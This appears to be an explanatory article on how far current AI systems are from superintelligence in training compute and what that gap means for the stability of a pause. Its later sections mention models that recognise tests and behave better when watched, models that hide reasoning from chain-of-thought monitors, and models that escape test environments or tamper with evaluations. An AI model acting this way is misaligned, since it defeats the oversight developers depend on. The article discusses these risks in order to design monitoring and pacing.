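# How much more training compute separates today's AI from superintelligence, and what that means for when to pause

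## What it means to measure the distance to superintelligence in training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The leading systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers. A developer trains one by having it predict text and code, checking each prediction, and adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the next one. All of this is arithmetic, and for most of the past decade, developers who used more of it got more capable models.

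Because operations can be counted, forecasters use them to estimate how much more training compute separates the best AI of the day from a system that would transform the world or far surpass human ability. Their estimates differ by many factors of ten. This gap matters for any attempt to slow AI development, because its size at the start partly determines how long the restraint could last before somebody built a dangerous system anyway. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, published articles on how companies might pace the most advanced AI work.

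### Counting operations

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition, say) on numbers with a fractional part. The total for a training run is a product of four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the manufacturer's stated peak speed that the chips actually reach. They fall short of the peak partly because they spend time waiting for data. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, makes a convenient worked case because details of its training leaked. The leaked data, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports them, suggest about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia rates an A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in a number format common in training. Take 95 days, which is 8.2 million seconds, and suppose that the chips reached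 a third of their peak:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.33 × (8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The utilisation is a guess, and at one half the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁵. Still, 2.1 × 10²⁵ matches the estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites. That match is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI may well have worked from the same leak. The unit is also open to interpretation, because vendors define the peak and chips run faster on less precise numbers. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns that without a fixed reference, changes in how compute is defined can hide engineering gains. A law that sets a FLOP limit therefore has to specify which operations count.

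Totals this large are easier to compare in powers of ten. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so two OOMs are a factor of one hundred and a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so GPT-4 took about 11,000 times as much, or 4 OOMs more.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. The usual measure of pretraining is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so a lower loss is better.

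Scaling laws are formulas that connect loss with compute. Researchers fit them to a range of training runs and extrapolate to larger ones. A common form is

loss = floor + A × (training compute)^(−a)

where A and a are constants from the fit, and the floor is the error that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable. Multiply the compute by ten and the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion, wherever the model started. With a = 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, a model that stands 1.00 above the floor drops to 0.89, then to 0.79, then to 0.71. The falls are similar in size, and each takes ten times the compute of the one before. On an ordinary axis nearly every model in history would crowd against the left edge. On a logarithmic axis, with one OOM per step, the steady progress becomes visible.

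Steady progress requires rapidly growing amounts of compute. A model one hundred times larger every two years would require ten times more computing capacity each year, which Josh You of Epoch AI, speaking to Transformer, called unrealistic. But a developer also loses less than one might expect by giving up compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues about American companies. Giving up half of it sets a developer back 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

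### What the loss leaves out

Nobody can tell from a scaling law what a model with a given loss will be able to do. OpenAI, for example, measures loss on a fixed set of code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could benefit from reasoning in written steps. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%, which seems a small gap compared with the difference between the two products. OpenAI reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki stressed that it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more abilities to appear between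 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

The floor on loss is also unknown. According to Mint's *Explained*, one of Pachocki's caveats is that apparent progress will slow near the floor, while ever smaller reductions in loss correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

Then there is everything that happens after pretraining. Developers go on to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, grants that loss can forecast the strength of a model after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The omission is large. The Chinese technology site behind ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's in-house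 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern over a longer period, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. So a forecaster who measures AI progress by loss will sometimes report a standstill when capabilities are improving rapidly.

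### Effective compute

A related weakness of raw FLOP counts is that they leave out improvements in methods. In OpenAI's data, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in both research and compute, and a FLOP count captures only the compute.

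Effective compute puts the two into one number:

effective compute = physical FLOP × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier compares today's methods with those of a chosen reference year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as f, where the old methods need C FLOP to reach some performance and the new ones need C/f. Suppose a developer uses 10 times the FLOP of an earlier run, with methods 3 times as efficient. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 30, or about 1.5 OOMs (log₁₀ 30 ≈ 1.48). The multiplier also shows how much less hardware is needed to reach the same performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example where methods improve threefold a year, so a model that needs 10,000 chips one year needs only about 1,000 two years later.

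The distance between two models depends on whether one counts only physical training compute or also improvements in methods. GPT-4 used 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more physical compute than GPT-2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better pretraining methods added a further factor of 5 to 50, and puts the total at 5 to 6 OOMs (multiplying its figures out gives 4.7 to 5.7). Including improvements made after pretraining, such as the tuning that turned GPT-3 into a conversational assistant, brings the paper's total to about 7. A claim about "OOMs of progress" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which improvements are counted.

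The multiplier can also change with scale, because a new method may save a small fraction of the compute on a small run and a much larger fraction on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that the multiplier can therefore appear to rise year after year as runs grow, even if nobody has invented anything new. Effective compute is still the best single measure available, but it is an approximation over many OOMs.

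### The remaining gap, and to what

With that scale in hand, the distance to a target is

remaining gap = log₁₀ (effective compute that the target needs ÷ effective compute of the best current system)

If the best system is at 10²⁶ and the target needs 10²⁹ (both numbers invented), the gap is 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Changing the reference year doesn't change the gap, as long as the multiplier does not vary with scale, because the change raises or lowers both numbers by the same factor. The gap is then how many times more FLOP a developer would need to reach the target with today's methods.

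The denominator is a matter of estimation. The numerator is far harder, and it depends on the target. Writers on the subject have at least five in mind, often without saying which:

- Transformative AI has an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This is a definition by consequences, so a system with very uneven abilities could meet it.
- Human-level AI can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled humans. Writers who say AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually mean this, though the bar moves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.
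- Automated AI research requires a system that can do the work of AI researchers and engineers. It could arrive before human-level AI, since it is one profession and most of the work happens on computers.
- Superintelligence is far better than the best humans, or groups of them, at nearly all cognitive work.
- The danger level is the capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe itself or build a successor that could.

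A person who puts superintelligence 6 OOMs away and a person who puts the danger level 1 OOM away may agree about everything, because they are measuring distances to different levels. The timing of a pause depends mostly on the danger level, which can be well below superintelligence because a harmless system that is good at AI research may produce a dangerous successor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) draws the line lower still, to include systems that somebody could modify to be dangerous or to produce a dangerous successor. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and his paper recommends a conservative approach, but his reason for guarding this line is hard to dismiss. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards, and no government could readily prove to another that it had deleted every copy, so reaching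 the level even once may create a lasting risk.

### What a pause holds still

People use the word "pause" for several different policies. A halt forbids training any system more capable than existing ones. A compute cap forbids only training runs above a stated number of FLOP. In the version Barnett analyses, governments also gather large chip clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine the cap, while people keep using existing models. A slowdown lets capability keep rising, but more slowly. Anthropic's decision to move the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 is a small, voluntary example. Withholding finished models from the public is none of these, because developers keep training and, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* observes, keep learning from it.

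Limits can also be set on measures other than FLOP. Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss together with other measurements. The table above implies that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

Every one of these policies freezes or slows some inputs and leaves others moving. In OOMs, the gap shrinks each year by

log₁₀ (growth in FLOP of the largest run) + log₁₀ (growth in efficiency)

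A cap at the size of today's largest run sets the FLOP term to zero. The efficiency term remains, though it might shrink, because some improvements only show up in large runs, or grow, if AI systems take over the research. Whether a pause is stable, meaning that nobody reaches the danger level before its intended end, therefore depends on how large the gap is at the start and how fast it keeps shrinking. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and reaching the danger level would take 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods. Once methods are ten times as efficient, a run at the cap would reach the danger level. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year, at which rates this would take between seven months and a little over two years.

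Nobody in this example has cheated. The pause fails on technical stability, which is whether the rules keep everyone who follows them below the danger level. Political stability is whether the parties will follow the rules at all. AI Impacts lists ways a cap might suddenly end: the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government changes its mind or is alarmed by a rival's progress. The consequences would depend on the overhang, meaning the unused chips, algorithms or model abilities that have built up by then, and on the breakout time, meaning how long an actor who leaves the pause would need to reach the danger level. Rivals are also unlikely to hold back for long because of a promise they cannot check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to Anthropic's delay because no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one.

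The two kinds of stability can conflict. As methods improve, governments can restore technical stability by lowering the cap, but they then have to cover smaller clusters with more owners and inspect them more intrusively. According to AI Impacts, monitoring every run above 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier than monitoring every run above 10²⁰ FLOP.

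## Where the best systems of late 2026 stand on the compute scale

The natural starting point for counting the orders of magnitude (OOMs) still ahead is the number of operations used to train the best current models, which most developers keep secret. GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is still one of the better-documented cases. For later models, outsiders have to estimate training compute from chip counts and occasional disclosures.

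### Physical training compute

Each GPT release up to GPT-4 was roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the one before, according to Transformer, and a GPT-5 on that trend would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier.

A shortage of chips explains part of this. Josh You of Epoch AI counts an H100, Nvidia's mainstream chip at the time, as about three of the A100s that trained GPT-4. GPT-4's 25,000 A100s were therefore worth about 8,300 H100s. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is 48 times as large, so at the same pace it would occupy

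8,300 × 48 ≈ 400,000 H100s for 95 days

or 200,000 for twice as long. You puts the minimum at 200,000 and OpenAI's entire stock at the start of 2025 at around 500,000, much of which the company needed for serving users and running experiments. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance, so the giant run could wait.

The most useful figure for 2026 comes from Anthropic, which disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. One ITHome (IT之家) article credits the disclosure to Kaplan and adds that many of the models took far less compute. Another, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, credits it to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, and reports his statement that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

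A total of 10²⁶ FLOP is 4.8 times GPT-4's training compute, or 0.7 OOMs more. Physical compute grew by 4 OOMs in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In the more than three years since GPT-4, at least one company has stayed at the frontier with some models that used less than 0.7 OOMs more compute than GPT-4. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

The figure is less informative about the very largest models. It covers most released models, so a few may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and it excludes Anthropic's unreleased models. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

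McCandlish says that models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP have advanced the frontier, and he thinks regulators should take note. If he is right, a compute cap at 10²⁶, which sounds strict next to the trend of the early 2020s, would have allowed some of the best models of 2026. When Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, it described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because it believes it trains more efficiently, but this is a guess, since it cannot see the rivals' figures.

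There is also some doubt about what to count as training compute. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. These can use a lot of compute, which regulatory formulas often omit. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that reinforcement learning for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used almost as much compute as pretraining. If the two were equal, counting only pretraining would miss half the total, or 0.3 OOMs.

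The frontier of late 2026 is probably near 10²⁶ FLOP, give or take half an OOM, though someone may have done a larger run without announcing it. The same commenter expected single companies to complete one-gigawatt data-centre campuses in 2026, so the hardware for such a run may well exist. Half an OOM is a small error by the standards of this subject, and methods are a bigger problem.

### OpenAI's loss curve

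A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is far better than one trained with the same compute in 2023 would have been. Pretraining loss reflects at least part of this difference, because it falls with better methods as well as with more compute.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5, all on the same held-out snapshot of company code. Perplexity, the quantity behind the numbers, has an intuitive meaning, which HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains with an example. A model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm. If it uses natural logarithms, the values convert like this:

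| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equally likely candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model behind its mathematics results | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.0 |

The Microsoft entry is included because the company had MAI-2 Base tested on OpenAI's dataset, where it scored close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from different companies are otherwise hard to compare. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that developers train on different mixtures of data and cut text into tokens differently.

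One can try to turn a fall in loss into OOMs of effective compute by running a scaling law backwards:

OOMs gained = [log₁₀ (old loss − floor) − log₁₀ (new loss − floor)] ÷ a

With the illustrative exponent a = 0.05, the fall in loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 implies a gain in effective compute of 1.6 OOMs if the floor is zero, 2.5 if it is 0.3, and 4.0 if it is 0.5. These floors are invented, and doubling the exponent would halve every gain. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. Even a loss measured without error would therefore leave the best model's effective compute uncertain by a couple of OOMs.

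Pachocki uses the curve differently, as a measure of progress that he argues should stay informative for longer than benchmarks. Most modern tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and the tests of GPT-2's time were largely exhausted by GPT-4. He also thinks that abilities can appear suddenly along the curve, and his main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. The Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions came in one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki suggests that something similar could happen in AI research "as soon as 2027", since researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

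This is why Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits. They would not go past a given level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (checking the reasoning steps a model writes out before it answers). Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone, though unused chips and methods could accumulate while each limit was in force. Pachocki expects today's audits of alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's) to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with pretraining if it accelerates as much as it could.

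### Why the curve bent in 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, excluding its latest internal model, and found that the slope increased in February 2026. The rate rose from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, so six months at the new rate brings about as much change as three and a half years at the old one.

If the new rate lasts, OpenAI's models would go from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.70 to 0.68 in five to six months. At the old rate, they would take 2.7 to 3.6 years.

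The most mundane explanation is a backlog of research and chips. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, right at the bend. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the chips it had built up in the meantime for a few successively larger runs. gw guesses that GPT-6.2, a later model in the series, came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the schedule is feasible. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

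Public evidence supports at least part of this. GPT-4.5 had reached a loss of 0.876 by February 2025, before OpenAI went back to less pretraining for GPT-5. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5. Some of the steep fall in 2026 was therefore OpenAI returning to a level it had already reached with a big, expensive model. That return does not explain the further fall to 0.76, which gw has to attribute to the delayed scale-up and the stored research. OpenAI's explanation, long-term investment, is close to gw's, though the company credits automation with part of the acceleration and says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

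If the backlog explains most of the bend, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. It is too early to tell whether this is happening, because the data cover only about nine months after the break.

The bend may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, could also contribute to the bend. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for the change. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure). Each token then carries more text and is harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.904 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, a clear improvement instead of the apparent standstill. The early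 part of the curve would be steeper and the bend milder. But a single tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o cannot explain a sharp fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

The choice of test data matters as well. Researchers had commonly reported perplexity on a single body of text and assumed it carried over to others, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures how well models fit 546 separate domains of English and code. OpenAI's snapshot is all one company's code. If the 2026 models trained on a larger share of code, or on code more like OpenAI's, their loss on the snapshot would fall by more than their loss on text in general.

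OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the FLOP used to train each of the 13 models, which would help distinguish the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. Losses on other kinds of text would test whether the result is an artefact of the text used. The dates of the training runs would also help, because METR's chart uses release dates, so a model that OpenAI held back for some months appears later than it should.

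### Capability gains at an unchanged loss

Strangely, measures of finished models' capabilities did not bend along with the loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. The loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model working on a benchmark problem can write pages of reasoning before answering. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

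The opposite pattern, in which capability rises while loss stays the same, is much better documented. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is one example, and his own company's models are another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have practically the same loss, ITHome reports, yet they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

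Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 scored 137 against GPT-4o's 127, with a loss 0.028 lower, and neither is one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Lower loss and more reinforcement learning both raise capability, and a developer can do one without the other, so a single number can't describe where a model stands.

The two also arrive at different times in different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that OpenAI alone was responsible. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why that later speed-up couldn't simply be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. Rodriguez reports, however, that METR's best guess attributes about 80% of Anthropic's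 current speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research.

Whether AI progress appears to have sped up can depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but none on an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions.

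Kaplan thinks all this counts against using loss as the only limit. He agrees with Pachocki that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, and he published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, in return for OpenAI's. But a developer that reached a loss limit could keep raising capability through reinforcement learning. It could also manipulate the measure. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For instance, a company might stay within the limit by leaving the kind of code used to measure loss out of pretraining, then teaching the model to program afterwards.

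He also worries that a limit on pretraining might push developers to rely even more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals that nobody intended. Anthropic's automated misalignment tests are at most suggestive evidence that more pretraining is safer. Misalignment scores fall as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Kaplan warns that models have also become more aware of being tested, and a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested.

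Kaplan concedes a good deal to Pachocki on chain-of-thought monitoring. A stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked. Pretraining may therefore make written reasoning less informative to the monitors that depend on it, which is a reason to track pretraining loss regardless of benchmark results. Kaplan still thinks that separate monitoring models could catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers made the monitors more capable as the models grew.

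Kaplan wants several measures instead of a single threshold: benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also bring in resident outside auditors and have companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. He and Pachocki disagree less than they seem to, since Pachocki's limits rest on "perplexity and other measurements" and Pachocki himself lists as a weakness that written reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity. They still disagree about how much weight perplexity should carry. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus of METR, who is unsure that perplexity is exactly right for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from gains in compute efficiency.

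### What existing models could do with more training

All these measures describe models as their developers have trained and tested them so far. Getting an existing model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation, and nobody can be sure it is complete. Success on a task proves that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with better elicitation.

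The standard example is GPT-4, which was good at reasoning in written steps. By Pachocki's account, this led OpenAI to train for that ability deliberately and create its reasoning models. Someone who tested GPT-4o in May 2024 without access to OpenAI's reinforcement learning could not have measured the 22 points that o3 would add less than a year later.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-4.5, whose pretraining was better. If the training that separates o3 from GPT-4o had added the same 22 points to GPT-4.5, the resulting model would have scored 159. This estimate is crude, because the gain could be smaller or larger on another base model. But it shows that a developer may be able to make a big advance without any new pretraining.

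Outside evaluators are at a particular disadvantage. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model's release, says the British government's AI safety institute probably had only shallow access to it. If so, the post argues, it would be unsurprising if the evaluators missed dangerous abilities that users later found with much more time and newer techniques. Google DeepMind, by comparison, let outside testing groups turn its safety filters down or off, but even testers with that access can't use training methods that will only be developed over the next year.

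Forecasters are more likely to overestimate the remaining gap than to underestimate it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that improvements made after pretraining were worth roughly 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If the best model of late 2026 can still gain another OOM from such improvements, a target that seems 3 OOMs away based on today's test scores would take only 2 OOMs of new pretraining. Forecasters who look only at public systems also overestimate the gap because they miss the progress in unreleased models.

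The remaining gains from reinforcement learning may be limited. The commenter who estimated Grok 4's compute argues that reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining from a very low base, and that this speeds progress only while the catching-up lasts. If it stopped soon, it would bring the longer trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete forward by less than a year in total. Some of that one-off gain is already in the 2026 scores. But better training methods could still get more out of the same base models, and the compute estimate does not rule that out.

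## Estimates of the compute needed for human-level or transformative AI

Published estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative or human-level system range from about 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Most of the well-known estimates date from 2020 to 2023, before the first reasoning models, and are best treated as historical estimates. Most are stated in FLOP at the algorithmic efficiency of their time, so they are figures for effective compute with 2020, 2022 or 2023 as the reference year.

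### Biological anchors

The most influential estimate comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She estimated how much compute researchers would need to train a transformative model with 2020 methods and a few years to refine them. Because nobody had trained such a model, she based her estimate on how much computation had gone into producing the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence.

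She starts from Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives his range as roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second, so Carlsmith's central figure works out to between 0.5 and 100 operations per signal, though how many operations a signal is worth is a matter of judgement.

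The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

Training GPT-4 took 21 times as much compute. Cotra thought the raw figure was far too low and multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary. One of her reasons was that AI systems learn less from each example than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Another reason was that machines typically cost 3 to 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more to make than their natural counterparts.

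She then adjusted her estimate to reflect that no one had yet built transformative AI. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, so if a little more compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷. In Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her work, the final median for this anchor is about 10²⁸ FLOP.

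For the three neural-network anchors, she imagined a network that runs at ten times the brain's speed and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The calculation is

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters. Cotra calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. About a second may be enough for predicting the next word, but it could take years for learning to acquire new skills over months, as people do. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the range into three.

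The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed but shrinks the network to 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years. Cotra tested it using mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learns new video games quickly should have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020, but researchers had tried to build such models and failed.

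Finally, the evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, whose brain performs 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second in total, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
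|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 1,000 seconds to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁷ | 15% |
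| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Epoch AI gives the short-horizon anchor 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%. But Cotra gives the short-horizon anchor about 20%, and she puts the chance that the long-horizon anchor or less compute would be enough at 80%, which leaves 15% for the long-horizon anchor.

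The obvious weakness is that the answer varies by 5 orders of magnitude depending on horizon length alone, and in 2020 there was hardly any evidence about horizon length. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. That seems fair, since it is hard to see why training should need more computation than evolution did, though any estimate below that limit is much easier to dispute.

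### Reading the requirement off a scaling law

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute needed without relying on biology. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) Their Direct Approach assumes that if nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists. They then estimate how much compute it would take to make the two sets of papers indistinguishable over a long text.

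Epoch AI's forecasting model starts from a scaling law that splits compute into its two components:

loss = floor + A ÷ (parameters)^0.34 + B ÷ (training tokens)^0.28

with A = 306 and B = 411. The part of the loss above the floor has a second meaning: it is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets about whether a human or the model wrote the text. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9). People are worse judges than that, so Epoch AI adds a slowdown factor, with a median of 53, for how many times more text they need:

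tokens needed = slowdown × 2.2 ÷ (loss − floor)

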